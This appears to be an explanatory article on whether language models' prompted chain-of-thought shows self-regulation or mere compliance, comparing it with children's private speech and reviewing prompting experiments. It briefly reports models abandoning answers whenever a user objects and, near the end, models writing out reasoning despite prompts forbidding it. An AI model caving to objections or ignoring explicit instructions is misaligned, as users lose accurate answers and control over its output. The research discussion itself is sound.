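# The prompt paradox: does prompted chain-of-thought show self-regulation or compliance with the prompt?

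## The objection and the study that named it

The prompt paradox is the objection that a language model may write as if it were thinking aloud only because its instructions led it to. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, often write sentences such as "first I need the total" or "wait, that looks wrong". An observer may take these as a sign that the model is keeping track of its own work and correcting course. But somebody has usually asked for such sentences, for example by telling the model to reason step by step or by setting a scene in which a character would naturally talk to itself.

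Suppose a driving examiner tells a learner to talk through what she is doing, and she says "mirror, signal, slowing for the junction". Her words alone don't show whether the commentary guides her driving. She may be using it to remember the mirror, or she may be driving on habit and talking because the examiner wants her to. The case looks different if she is alone in the car, mutters "wrong lane, go round again" and then goes round again, because nobody asked her to speak, something had gone wrong, and her driving changed.

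*Private speech* (Liang, Tay and Dennis, January 2026) named the prompt paradox while comparing the self-talk of a language model with that of small children. It contrasts compliance with self-regulation. Compliance means producing text because the prompt asks for or invites it, whether or not the task needs it. Self-regulation means tracking one's own performance and using the results to change what one does. Psychologists have long had a related worry about demand characteristics, the cues from which human volunteers guess what an experimenter hopes to see.

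### How a model comes to write out its reasoning

A prompt is the text a model receives before it starts to write. It can contain a question, an instruction, worked examples or a character to play. Developers often put standing instructions in a separate part, the system prompt, which comes before anything the user types.

Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed how to elicit it by prompting alone. They put a few questions with worked solutions before a new question, and the model answered the new one in the same way. In one example, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The worked solution multiplies two by three and then adds five, where an ordinary example would give only the answer, eleven. According to *A Survey of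 Large Language Models* (2023), a plain instruction such as "Let's think step by step" is enough to elicit the reasoning without worked examples.

Training matters as much as the prompt. Developers first train a base model, which only continues text. Given an exam question, it may answer or write more exam questions. Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of how to respond to requests, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts it further towards responses that people prefer. The resulting model tends to do what the prompt asks, so it is natural to suspect that prompted chain-of-thought is compliance. A reasoning model has had further training, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards successful outputs), to write long reasoning before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

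### Private speech in children

Psychologists call talking aloud to oneself "private speech". Winsler (2009), in *Still Talking to Ourselves after All These Years*, gives the usual definition, which is audible speech that the speaker doesn't address to another person. The definition doesn't require the speech to be useful, and the first argument about private speech was over whether it is.

Jean Piaget described the phenomenon in 1923 and called it egocentric speech. By his count, it made up 44 to 47 per cent of the recorded talk of children in their seventh year. He thought it was immature social speech, not adapted to the listener because a small child can't yet take another person's point of view. He also believed that it didn't help the child with what they were doing, and that it faded as the child learned to converse.

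Lev Vygotsky set up much the same situations as Piaget but added obstacles. A child getting ready to draw would find that the paper or the right colour of pencil was missing. Vygotsky reports in *Thinking and Speaking* that these children used almost twice as much egocentric speech as children whose drawing went smoothly. One child, missing a blue pencil, talked himself into using the red one and wetting it to make it look blue. Another, aged five and a half, was drawing a streetcar when his pencil point snapped. He kept trying briefly, muttered "It's broken", then switched to watercolours and painted a streetcar that had been in an accident.

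Vygotsky concluded that this speech is a stage between being guided by others and guiding oneself. Adults direct a child with words, the child begins saying those words aloud to himself, and later they become silent inner speech. Vygotsky also noticed that as children get older, their remarks move from the end or a turning point of an action to its beginning, where they can work as a plan.

Piaget read Vygotsky's criticism only decades later. In *Comments on Vygotsky's critical remarks* (Piaget, 1962), he accepted that egocentric speech is where inner speech starts and found the observations on blocked activity very interesting, but he still thought Vygotsky had underrated egocentrism itself. He also stopped considering the rate of egocentric speech a valid measure of egocentrism, because it varied so much with setting and situation. The same variation makes counts of self-talk hard to compare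 across studies.

### The block-play experiment

Liang and colleagues made a text version of a standard task from this literature, in which a child plays with building blocks. They tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model with instruction tuning but without the extra training of a reasoning model. They chose it because a reasoning model has learned to produce planning and self-evaluation, and they wanted to see what a model produced by default. This choice removes one source of self-talk but leaves the prompt and the training that makes a model follow prompts.

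In eight trials, the system prompt told GPT-4o that it was a child in a room with playing blocks on the floor, and that "there is no one else here to talk to". The child was three years old in half the trials and four in the other half. The researchers typed nothing after that. In each trial they let the model reply 20 times in a row, with at most 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply, and fed each reply back in so that the monologue could build on itself. GPT-4o wrote both speech and stage directions, such as walking over to the blocks and picking them up. The researchers separated out the speech, which left 509 utterances such as "Ooo, blocky!", with between 22 and 94 per trial.

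Two of the researchers then sorted every utterance into ten categories that developmental psychologists use for children's speech. The categories are exclamations, nonwords such as humming, descriptions of the task or surroundings, descriptions of oneself, evaluative or motivational remarks, plans, commands to oneself, questions and answers, transitions ("okay, next"), and Other. They agreed almost completely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, so the labels are reliable. The fact that all 509 utterances could be categorized is less informative, because any utterance that didn't fit elsewhere could be labeled Other.

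Liang and colleagues based their comparison with children on two earlier studies. Winsler, De León and colleagues (2003), in *Private speech in preschool children*, observed 32 three- and four-year-olds on problem-solving tasks, including building with blocks to match a model. Uçar and Sofu (2021), in *Semantic Content of Turkish Children’s Private Speech*, recorded children at free play, and Liang and colleagues used the data from the 18 who were three or four. For each source, they calculated the share of speech in each category, then correlated the shares.

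| Profiles compared | Correlation across ten categories |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and the 2003 study | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o and the 2021 study | 0.93 |
| The 2003 study and the 2021 study | 0.13 |

The model resembles one group of children very closely and the other not at all, and the two groups barely resemble each other. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the task. The 2003 children had a goal and an adult's help towards it, while the 2021 children and GPT-4o had an open-ended task. They also suggest that the kind of task shapes private speech more than the difference between a child and a language model does. Three correlations are not much evidence for that claim. The two groups of children also differed in language and materials. Uçar and Sofu gave theirs a wooden toy house with figures, but no blocks.

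The correlation of 0.93 is also weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. Descriptions of the task and surroundings made up 48.8 per cent of GPT-4o's speech, and they were the largest category for the Turkish children too. A shared peak of that size nearly determines the correlation. Suppose two profiles each put 50 per cent into the same category and scatter the rest over the other nine, with no relation between the two scatters. The average share is 10 per cent, so the peak adds 40² = 1,600 to the covariance sum, and the nine small categories, which average 5.6 per cent, add about 178. If the scatter among the nine has a standard deviation of four points, it adds 9 × 4² = 144 to each profile's variance sum and nothing to the covariance. The correlation is then 1,778 / 1,922, or about 0.93.

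The real data clearly disagree away from the peak. Uçar and Sofu found no motivational or evaluative remarks in the private speech of the children they studied, and GPT-4o produced more of these remarks than either group of children.

### Why a matching profile cannot show regulation

Even a perfect match would leave the main question open, because a category count records what kind of thing a speaker said, and regulation depends on how the speech relates to what the speaker was doing before and after. "That looks crooked, I need to fix it" goes into the same category whether or not anything was crooked, and whether or not anyone fixed it. A tally would record the remark by the boy with the broken pencil as a single short description. The remark counts as evidence of regulation because the pencil's point snapped before he spoke and he changed his picture afterward.

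GPT-4o also had no blocks. A tower could lean or fall only in the text the model wrote, nobody scored a performance, and no obstacle came from outside, so there was little for the speech to regulate. The closest thing to behaviour in the output was the stage directions, which the researchers had set aside before counting.

To find out whether private speech regulates anything, developmental psychologists look beyond the profile. Winsler and colleagues found that the children whose self-talk was mostly off-task also showed less goal-directed behaviour in class. Fernyhough and Fradley, in *Private Speech on an Executive Task*, gave 46 five- and six-year-olds puzzles in which the child moves coloured balls between pegs to match a target. The apparatus always looked the same, so the puzzles, which took two to five moves, varied only in difficulty. As the Vygotskian account predicts, private speech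 peaked at difficulties the child could just about manage. Children who used more self-regulatory speech also did better on the puzzles in the same session, though not in the session a week later.

The amount of speech changed with the difficulty of the puzzles, but the mix of speech types did not shift towards the self-regulatory kind as the puzzles got harder. This is a problem for anyone hoping to infer self-regulation from the mix. Other tasks may give different results. Wall, Mulvihill and colleagues, in *Maternal parenting style and self-regulatory private speech content use in preschool children*, describe the regulatory content of private speech as linked to task difficulty and performance, but this too is a link between speech and something outside it.

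The children in the puzzle study also had a prompt. The experimenter told them that some children like to talk aloud during the game, and added, "You can do that if you like." Fernyhough and Fradley included this invitation because earlier work had found that it brings out more task-related speech. The invitation was the same for every puzzle, so it can't explain why the children talked more on some puzzles than on others.

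### The paradox in its authors' words

Liang and colleagues raise the objection as a "critical limitation" of their own method. They write that all the model's output came from prompts, and that prompts that direct an answer, as in chain-of-thought prompting, result "in the output being compliant to the prompt rather than true self-regulation". In their experiment, the child-play prompt "implicitly licenses narrative continuations", so they concede that "critics can plausibly argue that the utterances merely echo child-story templates" from the training data.

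The concession covers most of what the block-play experiment found. A prompt that describes a small child alone with toys reads like the opening of a story, and a likely way to continue it is with a small child's chatter. The researchers ran no trials that left out the child or put a second person in the room, so it is unknown how much of the chatter depends on the scene. Their own explanations of the profile also point away from regulation. They suggest that GPT-4o describes its surroundings so much because writers have to describe a setting for absent readers, though this is guesswork, since the breakdown of training data they give for GPT-4o comes from a 2020 paper on GPT-3. They attribute the encouraging remarks partly to instruction tuning and RLHF. They also think instruction tuning keeps a model on the subject of its prompt, which would explain why GPT-4o produced nothing in the Other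 category, against 20.6 per cent and 4.2 per cent for the two groups of children. These explanations account for GPT-4o's manner of speaking without assuming that it tracks how the building is going.

The word "spontaneous" is also confusing here. In research on children it normally means unprompted, but Liang and colleagues use it for speech in an open-ended context that leaves room for self-talk without requiring particular content. The block-play speech qualifies under their definition. They use "incidental" only for self-talk that appears in a task not designed to produce it, and they looked for it in a small serial-recall experiment in which they prompted only for the list.

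The paper's statement of the paradox goes too far in setting compliance against "true self-regulation", because a piece of text could be both. The learner driver speaks because the examiner told her to, and speaking may still be what gets her to check the mirror. On Vygotsky's account, all self-regulating speech starts out as somebody else's instruction, so speech that someone requested can still be self-regulating. Winsler notes, however, that early Western readers of Vygotsky were too quick to equate children's spontaneous private speech with verbal strategies that an adult had taught them, and that people often use a verbal strategy without its helping them. Fernyhough and Borghi, in *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool*, warn that telling volunteers to produce inner speech may yield something quite different from the natural kind. Together, these points support a more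 modest objection than the paper's, which is that prompted self-talk may be only compliance, and that the text alone can't show whether it is.

### The paper cited for the objection

Liang and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting for the claim that prompting yields compliance, but that paper doesn't test the claim. It tests whether written reasoning improves answers, and provides good evidence that it does. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In one control condition, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. In another, it gave the answer before the reasoning. Scores in both conditions were about the same as with no reasoning. The gain therefore came from writing the steps in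 words before the answer, not from extra computation.

This shows that the text helps the model reach the answer, which is less than self-regulation. Writing down that two times three is six before adding five is like using scrap paper. Self-regulation would require the model to notice mistakes in what it has written and act on them. When Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions by the LaMDA model, 46 per cent were right apart from a minor mistake, such as an arithmetic error or a missing step. The model did not correct those mistakes before giving its final answer.

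Some of their other results bear on compliance, although they didn't collect them for that purpose. Smaller models given the same worked examples wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than they did without it. On the easiest problems, which take a single step, the reasoning improved scores little or not at all, and sometimes lowered them. Models produced the form the prompt showed them even where it was useless or harmful, which is very close to the definition of compliance.

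Even so, the experiment doesn't show what a model would do without examples to steer it. The comparison prompt also had examples, but they gave only answers, which steered the model away from reasoning just as the worked examples steered it towards reasoning. Wei and colleagues leave open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'". To find out whether a model reasons because a problem requires it, an experimenter would need a prompt that neither encourages nor discourages reasoning.

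## What compliance, habit and self-regulation each predict

A language model that writes "wait, that looks wrong" may be following its prompt, repeating a phrase that training made common, or reacting to a mistake. The words are the same in all three cases, so an experimenter has to tell them apart by changing the prompt, the task or the model's text and seeing what else changes.

### Three explanations

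If compliance is the explanation, the reasoning and checking a model writes depend on the request, meaning whatever in the prompt asks for, invites or forbids them. They should disappear when the experimenter removes the request and stay much the same when she changes only the task's difficulty.

Liang and colleagues name only compliance and self-regulation as explanations, but self-directed text can also come from trained habit. A model may write such text when nobody asked for it and the task doesn't need it, because training made it likely. For example, a model trained on thousands of long solutions may write "let me double-check" before every answer, even when the question is two plus two. The absence of a request therefore doesn't prove self-regulation.

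Self-regulation predicts that the text will depend on need, meaning whatever in the task makes reasoning or checking useful, such as difficulty or an error already made. It also predicts that the model's later behaviour will depend on the text. Both hold for Vygotsky's boy, who spoke when his pencil broke and then changed his drawing to match what he had said.

A behavior is a habit if the model does it regardless of need. Being learned in training doesn't make it a habit, since everything a model does comes from training in some sense. A model that learned in training to recheck a sum only when the total looks implausible has learned to regulate itself. More than one explanation can also be true at once. A request may increase checking everywhere while need determines where most of it occurs, in which case the question is how much each contributes.

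### Four criteria

If chain-of-thought is self-regulating, a model given the same request should write more reasoning when the task calls for it and more checking when something has gone wrong. Habit can also produce more text on harder problems. These problems tend to be longer, and longer solutions tend to follow them in the training data, so a habit tied to such surface features would lengthen the text without the model tracking its own progress. Fernyhough and Fradley's ball-and-peg puzzles avoided this problem because they looked alike at every level of difficulty.

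Self-regulating text also changes what follows. Text written out of compliance can do the same, since steps written on request may work like scratch paper. A model can also benefit from writing without being guided by what it wrote. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes an experiment by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman in which models learned to write rows of dots before answering. The dots contained no plan or correction, yet the models reached 94 to 100 per cent accuracy with them on two artificial tasks that they couldn't solve without them. (The models in Wei and colleagues' study gained nothing from dots, but nobody had trained them to use any.) The experimenter therefore has to change what the text says and see whether the answer changes to match, because a lower score after deleting the text doesn't show that its content guided the answer.

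Another criterion is that corrections fall on errors. Suppose a model writes 200 solutions, half of them with a mistake. If it writes "wait, let me recheck" in 80 of the 100 faulty solutions and 80 of the 100 sound ones, the remark carries no information about whether a solution is wrong. A model that writes it in 50 faulty solutions and 5 sound ones flags fewer mistakes but gives much better evidence of tracking them. Corrections should also fall on the right line. If one line of a ten-line solution is wrong, a model that objects to a line at random will find the error 10 per cent of the time.

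The last criterion is that the model still writes the text when the request is removed. This mainly separates compliance from habit, so it is not the decisive test, even though the paradox is about prompting.

| Criterion | Compliance | Trained habit | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text responds to need | No | No, unless harder tasks also look different | Yes |
| The text changes what follows | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
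| Corrections fall on errors | Only by chance | Only by chance | More often than chance |
| The text survives removal of the request | No | Yes | Possibly |

A case for self-regulation needs evidence that the text responds to need and that it changes the answer. Text that meets only the first condition is accurate commentary, and text that meets only the second is a useful routine. The most direct evidence that the model is tracking its own performance is that it makes corrections where it has made errors.

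Some requests are conditional, such as "correct any mistake you find". A model that corrects only real mistakes is obeying the prompt, but compliance explains only why it looked for mistakes, not how it told them from correct work.

The least obvious entry in the table is the "possibly" in the bottom right corner. If being prompted ruled out self-regulation, that entry would have to be "yes", and any self-talk that stopped when the request stopped would count as mere compliance. Psychologists have been asking people to talk to themselves for decades, and we can use their results to check whether prompting does rule out self-regulation.

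### How far a request can carry people

Martin Orne, the psychologist who made demand characteristics a standard concern, looked for a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse to continue. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), he describes giving people about 2,000 sheets of paper, each with 224 sums on it. The experimenter took away their watches, told them to keep working and said he would return eventually. He gave up before they did, after five and a half hours. Orne then also told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still continued for hours. Afterwards they explained that it must have been a test of endurance or something similar.

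The volunteers complied without any need to, put in real effort and found reasons for what they did. So effort, persistence and a sensible explanation from the speaker are not evidence against compliance in self-talk.

Orne's method for handling the problem in hypnosis research applies well to language models. He had some volunteers fake being hypnotized in front of a hypnotist who didn't know which ones were faking. Anything the fakers could also do was not by itself evidence of a trance, though this didn't show that the other volunteers were faking too. Likewise, GPT-4o's chatter in the block-play experiment can't establish self-regulation if a model told to imitate a child thinking aloud would write the same thing.

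### Children who rehearse when told to

In 1966 the developmental psychologists John Flavell, David Beach and Jack Chinsky tested whether children name things to themselves in order to remember them. *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)* (Elliott, Morey et al., 2021) repeated the study in 17 laboratories and describes the original procedure. An experimenter pointed to some of seven pictures, one every two seconds, and the child then had to point to the same pictures in the same order. On some trials the child first waited 15 seconds in a toy space helmet with the visor down, while an observer trained in lip-reading watched the child's mouth. The child never had to speak, and the experimenters took care not to suggest naming the pictures but didn't forbid it.

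In the last version of the task, the child was asked to name each picture aloud when the experimenter pointed to it and again when recalling it. Nobody asked the child to speak during the 15-second delay in between. The original study had 20 children in each of three age groups, and the replication had 977 children across four age groups.

| Age | Named pictures at least once unasked, 1966 | Same, 2021 | Spoke during the delay, before and after the request to name, 1966 | Same, 2021 |
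|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 76% | 10%, then 35% | 39%, then 61% |
| 6 | not tested | 89% | not tested | 56%, then 72% |
| 7 | 60% | 93% | 35%, then 65% | 69%, then 80% |
| 10 | 85% | 94% | 50%, then 80% | 66%, then 83% |

Both studies found less naming among five-year-olds than among older children, but the amount at age five differed greatly between the studies. Elliott and colleagues can't say why, but they note that their children had 16 trials in which to speak, compared with six in 1966, and suggest that children may now be more willing to speak in front of an unfamiliar adult. If so, even unrequested self-talk depends partly on what children think the setting allows. Winsler reports a similar effect in adolescents, who were more likely to talk to themselves while working if someone nearby was doing so than if they were alone.

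The five- and six-year-olds who named pictures unasked also remembered longer lists. This is only a correlation, and children with better memories might also be more talkative. Memory also improved when the experimenters asked every child to name the pictures, which is better evidence that naming helps. The request always came last, so practice could explain the gain, but this is unlikely for children under ten, whose scores had fallen slightly from the first of the two earlier tasks to the second. By age ten, neither the request nor the children's own tendency to speak made much difference.

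Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell, in *Spontaneous and Induced Verbal Rehearsal in a Recall Task* (1967), studied whether children keep rehearsing when they are no longer asked to. From 89 children they picked those who seldom rehearsed and taught them to whisper the names of the pictures while they waited. Their recall rose to about the level of the children who rehearsed without being asked. When the experimenters told them they no longer had to whisper, more than half stopped.

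Psychologists call this pattern a production deficiency, in which the child "is capable of engaging in an effective strategy but doesn't do so spontaneously" (Winsler). Winsler also describes studies of tasks other than picture memory, in which children of about three rarely labelled the relevant features aloud on their own, but did so readily when asked and performed better as a result. Longer training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Kramer and Engle (1981) combined rehearsal training with explanations of what rehearsal is good for, recall improved on the trained task but not on others.

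So a prompted strategy can stop when the request does and still have helped while it was in use. The whispering helped memory even though it stopped once the experimenter no longer asked for it. The opposite also happens. In a utilization deficiency, a child uses a strategy without benefiting from it, and Winsler notes that children can be remarkably persistent with strategies that don't work. That looks more like a habit, and it would pass the test of continuing without a request.

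The production-deficiency experiments show that a request can produce speech that the speaker's performance then depends on, but not that this speech is self-regulation. A child who names every picture because an adult told her to is following a useful routine, and nothing in the procedure required her to notice that she was forgetting. The children's speech during the delay is better evidence of self-regulation, because the request didn't cover it and rehearsal should help most when a child has to remember a list in the dark. But naming the pictures aloud may have given them a hint to rehearse.

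### Teaching, forbidding and reporting self-talk

The self-talk that Donald Meichenbaum and Joseph Goodman taught in *Training Impulsive Children to Talk to Themselves* (1971) was built around handling mistakes, which rehearsal does not include. Their lessons applied Vygotsky's theory in a series of steps. First, an adult did a task while talking aloud. He asked what the job was, told himself to go slowly, made a slip on purpose, said that it was all right and corrected it. The child then did the task while the adult gave the instructions. After that, she gave the instructions herself, first aloud, then in a whisper, and finally silently.

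Their first experiment had 15 second-graders whose teachers found them hyperactive or lacking in self-control. One group learned the self-talk over four half-hour sessions, another spent the same time with the adult without learning it, and a third had no sessions. The children who learned the self-talk did better than both other groups on tests such as pencil mazes, and still did a month later, but their classroom behaviour didn't measurably change. In a second experiment, also with 15 children, impulsive children answered more slowly after only watching an adult talk through the task, but only those who also practised the self-talk made fewer errors.

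This is the strongest human evidence that prompted self-talk can become self-regulation. The self-talk started as imitation of a script, it affected accuracy, and some of the benefit outlasted the sessions. But with about five children in each group, the study is limited evidence for any conclusion. Meichenbaum and Goodman measured test scores, so they can't show that a child made an error, then said "no, that's wrong" and went back, as the criterion about errors requires.

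In *Should I Let Them Talk?*, Winsler, Manfra and Diaz (2007) told preschool children to talk aloud at some points during a task and to keep quiet at others. They found that 78 per cent of the children did as well or better when talking, but this includes children for whom talking made no difference. There is also no way to know what a quiet child is saying in her head. Experiments on adults get around this by having them repeat an irrelevant word throughout the task, which occupies inner speech too. According to Winsler, adults who do this lose much more time than usual when switching between two tasks, which is direct evidence that the switching depended on inner speech.

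Asking people to speak during a task doesn't always change how accurately they perform. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did it in silence. Telling people only to say aloud whatever came to mind had practically no effect on accuracy (a correlation of −0.03). People told to describe or explain what they were doing did better than those who worked in silence. Both kinds of instruction tended to make people take longer.

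So two requests that sound alike can produce speech with different functions. Plain thinking aloud seems to report thoughts that would have occurred anyway, while explaining creates new ones. This complicates the criterion that text should change what follows, because a person may track a problem closely and report it accurately without doing better for having spoken. If a model's text doesn't influence its answer, that counts against the text as the means of regulation but doesn't rule out internal tracking.

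### Whether a model's self-talk could count at all

Some philosophers doubt that behaviour of this kind, prompted or not, could ever be enough. Mann and Gregory (2024), in *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?*, questioned an OpenAI model from the same family as the original ChatGPT. They defined inner speech as linguistically structured internal representations that an agent generates and can access. When they asked the model whether it had inner speech, it answered that it did and that it often rehearsed what it was going to say.

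Even people's reports of whether they talked to themselves are poor evidence. According to Winsler, between half and two thirds of the adults in one group of studies denied talking to themselves just after doing so. In the replication of the picture-memory study, observers noticed 151 five-year-olds naming the pictures, but only 40 of them mentioned it afterwards.

Mann and Gregory therefore also set tasks that a person would normally solve by talking silently. In one, the model had to give only the last word of the answer it would otherwise have given. Asked for the first man on the moon, it gave "Armstrong". But asked for the second line of "Jingle Bells", it gave "bells", where a person would run through the line silently and arrive at "sleigh". In another task, it recognized that "dog" rhymes with "log" but denied that "shorten" rhymes with the invented word "lorten". It said that the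 vowels differ, then gave the same vowel for both. Rhyming is a reasonable test, since people who reported little inner speech were worse at judging rhymes in a study Buckner cites.

Mann and Gregory call the results mixed at best, but their main argument doesn't rest on the mistakes. Conversation is good evidence of a mind in people because, until recently, nothing without a mind could hold a conversation. A system that has learned to write plausible continuations from an enormous amount of human text will produce the signs of inner speech whether or not it has any. They conclude that, because we know how such a system works, "we should remain extremely reluctant to attribute inner speech" to it, even if it passes.

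This is a good argument against inferring self-regulation from the text, but a weaker one against every behavioural test. "Autocomplete" describes what a model learned to do, but not how it does it. Human writers tend to write "no, that's wrong" after mistakes, so a model could predict the phrase from how often it usually occurs, or by detecting the mistake. These two methods give different results when an experimenter moves the mistake. Self-regulation as defined here also doesn't require inner speech, because a model could use its visible chain-of-thought to correct its course.

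Buckner is about as sceptical of language models on their own. He describes them as lacking lasting memories and stable goals, and notes that a model told repeatedly that it is wrong will often switch between incompatible opinions. A model that changes its answer whenever somebody objects is correcting itself on request, whether or not it made an error. Buckner accepts that his description fits early models such as GPT-3 better than later ones.

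He proposes making the language model one part of a larger system, rather than treating it as the whole mind, so that its text does what inner speech does in people. One of his examples is a Google robot. A vision program describes the scene in words, another program reports whether the last action succeeded, and the language model uses this text to write the next step, which the robot carries out. In one trial, the researchers gave the robot a block too heavy to lift and told the system that this was why the action had failed. The next step the language model wrote was to find a lighter block.

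Here the model generates text in response to a real failure, and that text changes what the robot does, which is most of what self-regulation requires. But the model didn't detect the failure itself, and its words moved the robot because engineers had connected them to it, so the regulation belongs to the whole system. This fits Buckner's view that inner speech may need other components to do the monitoring and control. It is weaker evidence about whether a model on its own notices a wrong line when it rereads its chain-of-thought.

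Buckner also replies to critics who take a model's dependence on phrases such as "Let's think step by step" as a sign that it doesn't understand what it is doing. Adding such a phrase raised one version of GPT-3 from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on a set of arithmetic problems. Buckner writes that in twenty years of teaching introductory logic, he has seen simple reminders have dramatic effects on human students too. This is the production deficiency again, in which an ability helps when something cues it but otherwise goes unused. The comparison works best for a bare reminder, which contains no method. Worked examples show the model how to solve the problem as well as telling it to write the steps, so a gain from them may come from the prompt's content and not from an ability the model already had.

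## Changing the request: asking, not asking and forbidding

The most direct test for compliance is to keep the problem the same and change what the prompt says about reasoning. An experimenter might give a model the same word problem three times, first asking for reasoning, then not mentioning it, and finally forbidding it. If the model reasons only to comply with the prompt, it should reason only when asked, so reasoning that appears all three times needs another explanation.

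A prompt that doesn't mention reasoning can still steer a model toward answering directly, as Wei and colleagues' answer-only examples did. Ending the prompt with "The answer is" steers it even more strongly, since an answer is the natural continuation.

### Trigger phrases

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, ran the experiment behind the jump from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent that Buckner cites. They gave an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. After each problem they added "Let's think step by step" or one of 15 other phrases.

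| Kind of phrase | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | "Let's think step by step"; "First," | 45.7% to 78.7% |
| Irrelevant | "Abrakadabra!"; "It's a beautiful day" | 13.1% to 17.5% |
| Misleading | "Don't think. Just feel."; "By using the fact that the earth is round," | 9.3% to 18.8% |
| None | | 17.7% |

The irrelevant phrases are the most useful comparison because they allowed reasoning without asking for it. The model could generate any text after each phrase before a second prompt asked for the final number, yet it did no better than with no phrase. The no-phrase condition is less informative because its prompt ended with a cue for the answer, such as "The answer is". "Don't think. Just feel." also made almost no difference, probably because the model seldom reasoned unless asked, so there was little reasoning to suppress. This is an inference, since Kojima and colleagues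 scored the answers but didn't count how often reasoning appeared.

The helpful phrases also produced reasoning where it was no use. On a set of common-sense questions, "Let's think step by step" lowered accuracy from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent. On the arithmetic problems, the model sometimes reached the right answer, kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one. Both results fit compliance, because the model reasoned as requested even when it didn't need to.

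But Kojima and colleagues put each phrase after "A:", so it read as the start of the model's own answer rather than as an order. The phrase also raised the accuracy of PaLM, a base model, from 25.5 to 66.1 per cent. Nobody had trained PaLM to follow instructions, so the phrase probably helped by making a step-by-step solution the most likely continuation.

### Reasoning paths without a prompt

If the phrase only makes reasoning more likely, some of the model's possible replies without the phrase should already contain reasoning. Wang and Zhou (2024) looked for such replies in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and researchers usually take the most likely token at each step in such tests. Wang and Zhou instead started ten replies to each question, one from each of the ten most likely first tokens, and let the model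 continue each reply in the usual way. The prompt contained only the question, between the labels "Q:" and "A:".

In one question, a man buys 16 glasses. Each costs $5, but every second glass costs 60 per cent of that price. The most likely reply of PaLM-2 Large, a base model, was the wrong answer of "$60.00". The reply that started from the tenth most likely first token began "We can calculate the price of 16 glasses", worked through the discount and reached the correct total of $64.

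To pick out the good replies without knowing the answers, Wang and Zhou measured the model's confidence as the gap in probability between its first and second choice of token, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. The gap was 0.029 for the $60 reply and 0.994 for the $64 reply. On the first 100 questions of GSM8K, the most confident of the ten replies contained reasoning 88 per cent of the time. Choosing replies by confidence raised PaLM-2 Large's score on the benchmark from 34.8 to 63.2 per cent, close to the instruction-tuned version's 67.8 per cent.

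This is good evidence that the prompt doesn't supply the ability to reason in steps, but it doesn't show that the model uses the ability when needed. Without a request to reason, PaLM-2 usually gave only an answer, like the children who could rehearse but didn't. Sampling replies at random didn't help much, because the first token nearly always led to a direct answer. Wang and Zhou had to force unusual first tokens and then choose among the results, which took the place of asking the model to reason.

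Correct reasoning was also rarer on problems with more steps, where a model would need it most. PaLM-2 could produce it when a problem took one or two steps, but did poorly with three or more. One task was to say whether a coin was still heads up after some people had flipped it and others hadn't. The method was right 94 per cent of the time with two people and 57 per cent with three, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

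### Models that reason by default

Newer models often reason without being asked to. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, 25 times each under each of three prompts. One prompt told the model to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking", one told it to think step by step, and one gave no instruction. With no instruction, most replies opened with brief reasoning.

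Asking for reasoning improved the average scores of most ordinary chat models by up to 13.5 per cent compared with the direct prompt. For the three reasoning models, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 per cent to a gain of 3.1 per cent. Meincke and colleagues concluded that the request is rarely worth the extra time for reasoning models.

A small gain from asking a model to reason can mean that reasoning doesn't help, or that the model was already reasoning without being asked. An experimenter can only tell these apart by making sure that the model doesn't reason before giving its direct answer.

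### Requested and forced answers

In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) obtained direct answers in two ways. In the requested baseline, the prompt asked for only the final answer, without any working, but the model could write a reply of any length. In the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

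The researchers asked a Qwen model to give only the answer to a question about dividing 10 by two thirds. The model first explained that you divide by a fraction by multiplying by its reciprocal, and its reply was 84 tokens long. When the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer for it, the model completed it incorrectly.

The main experiment covered 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from five families and with up to 35 billion parameters. The researchers switched off any built-in reasoning mode. They called an answer long if it ran past 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. When the prompt asked for the answer alone, an average of 43 per cent of answers were long on each of GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 32 per cent were long on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks.

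They then repeated the mathematics problems with other requests, including one with no instruction about showing working and one that forbade it "under any circumstances". In a separate run, they put five example problems, with answers but no working, before the usual request.

| What the prompt contained | Long answers on mathematics |
|---|---|
| No instruction about working | 100% |
| A request for the answer alone | 43% |
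| An outright ban on working | 33% |
| A request for the answer alone, after five answer-only examples | 4% |

(The first and last rows are for GSM8K.) The request clearly makes a large difference, as compliance predicts. But compliance alone would bring the third row close to zero, and a third of the answers were still long when the prompt explicitly forbade showing the working.

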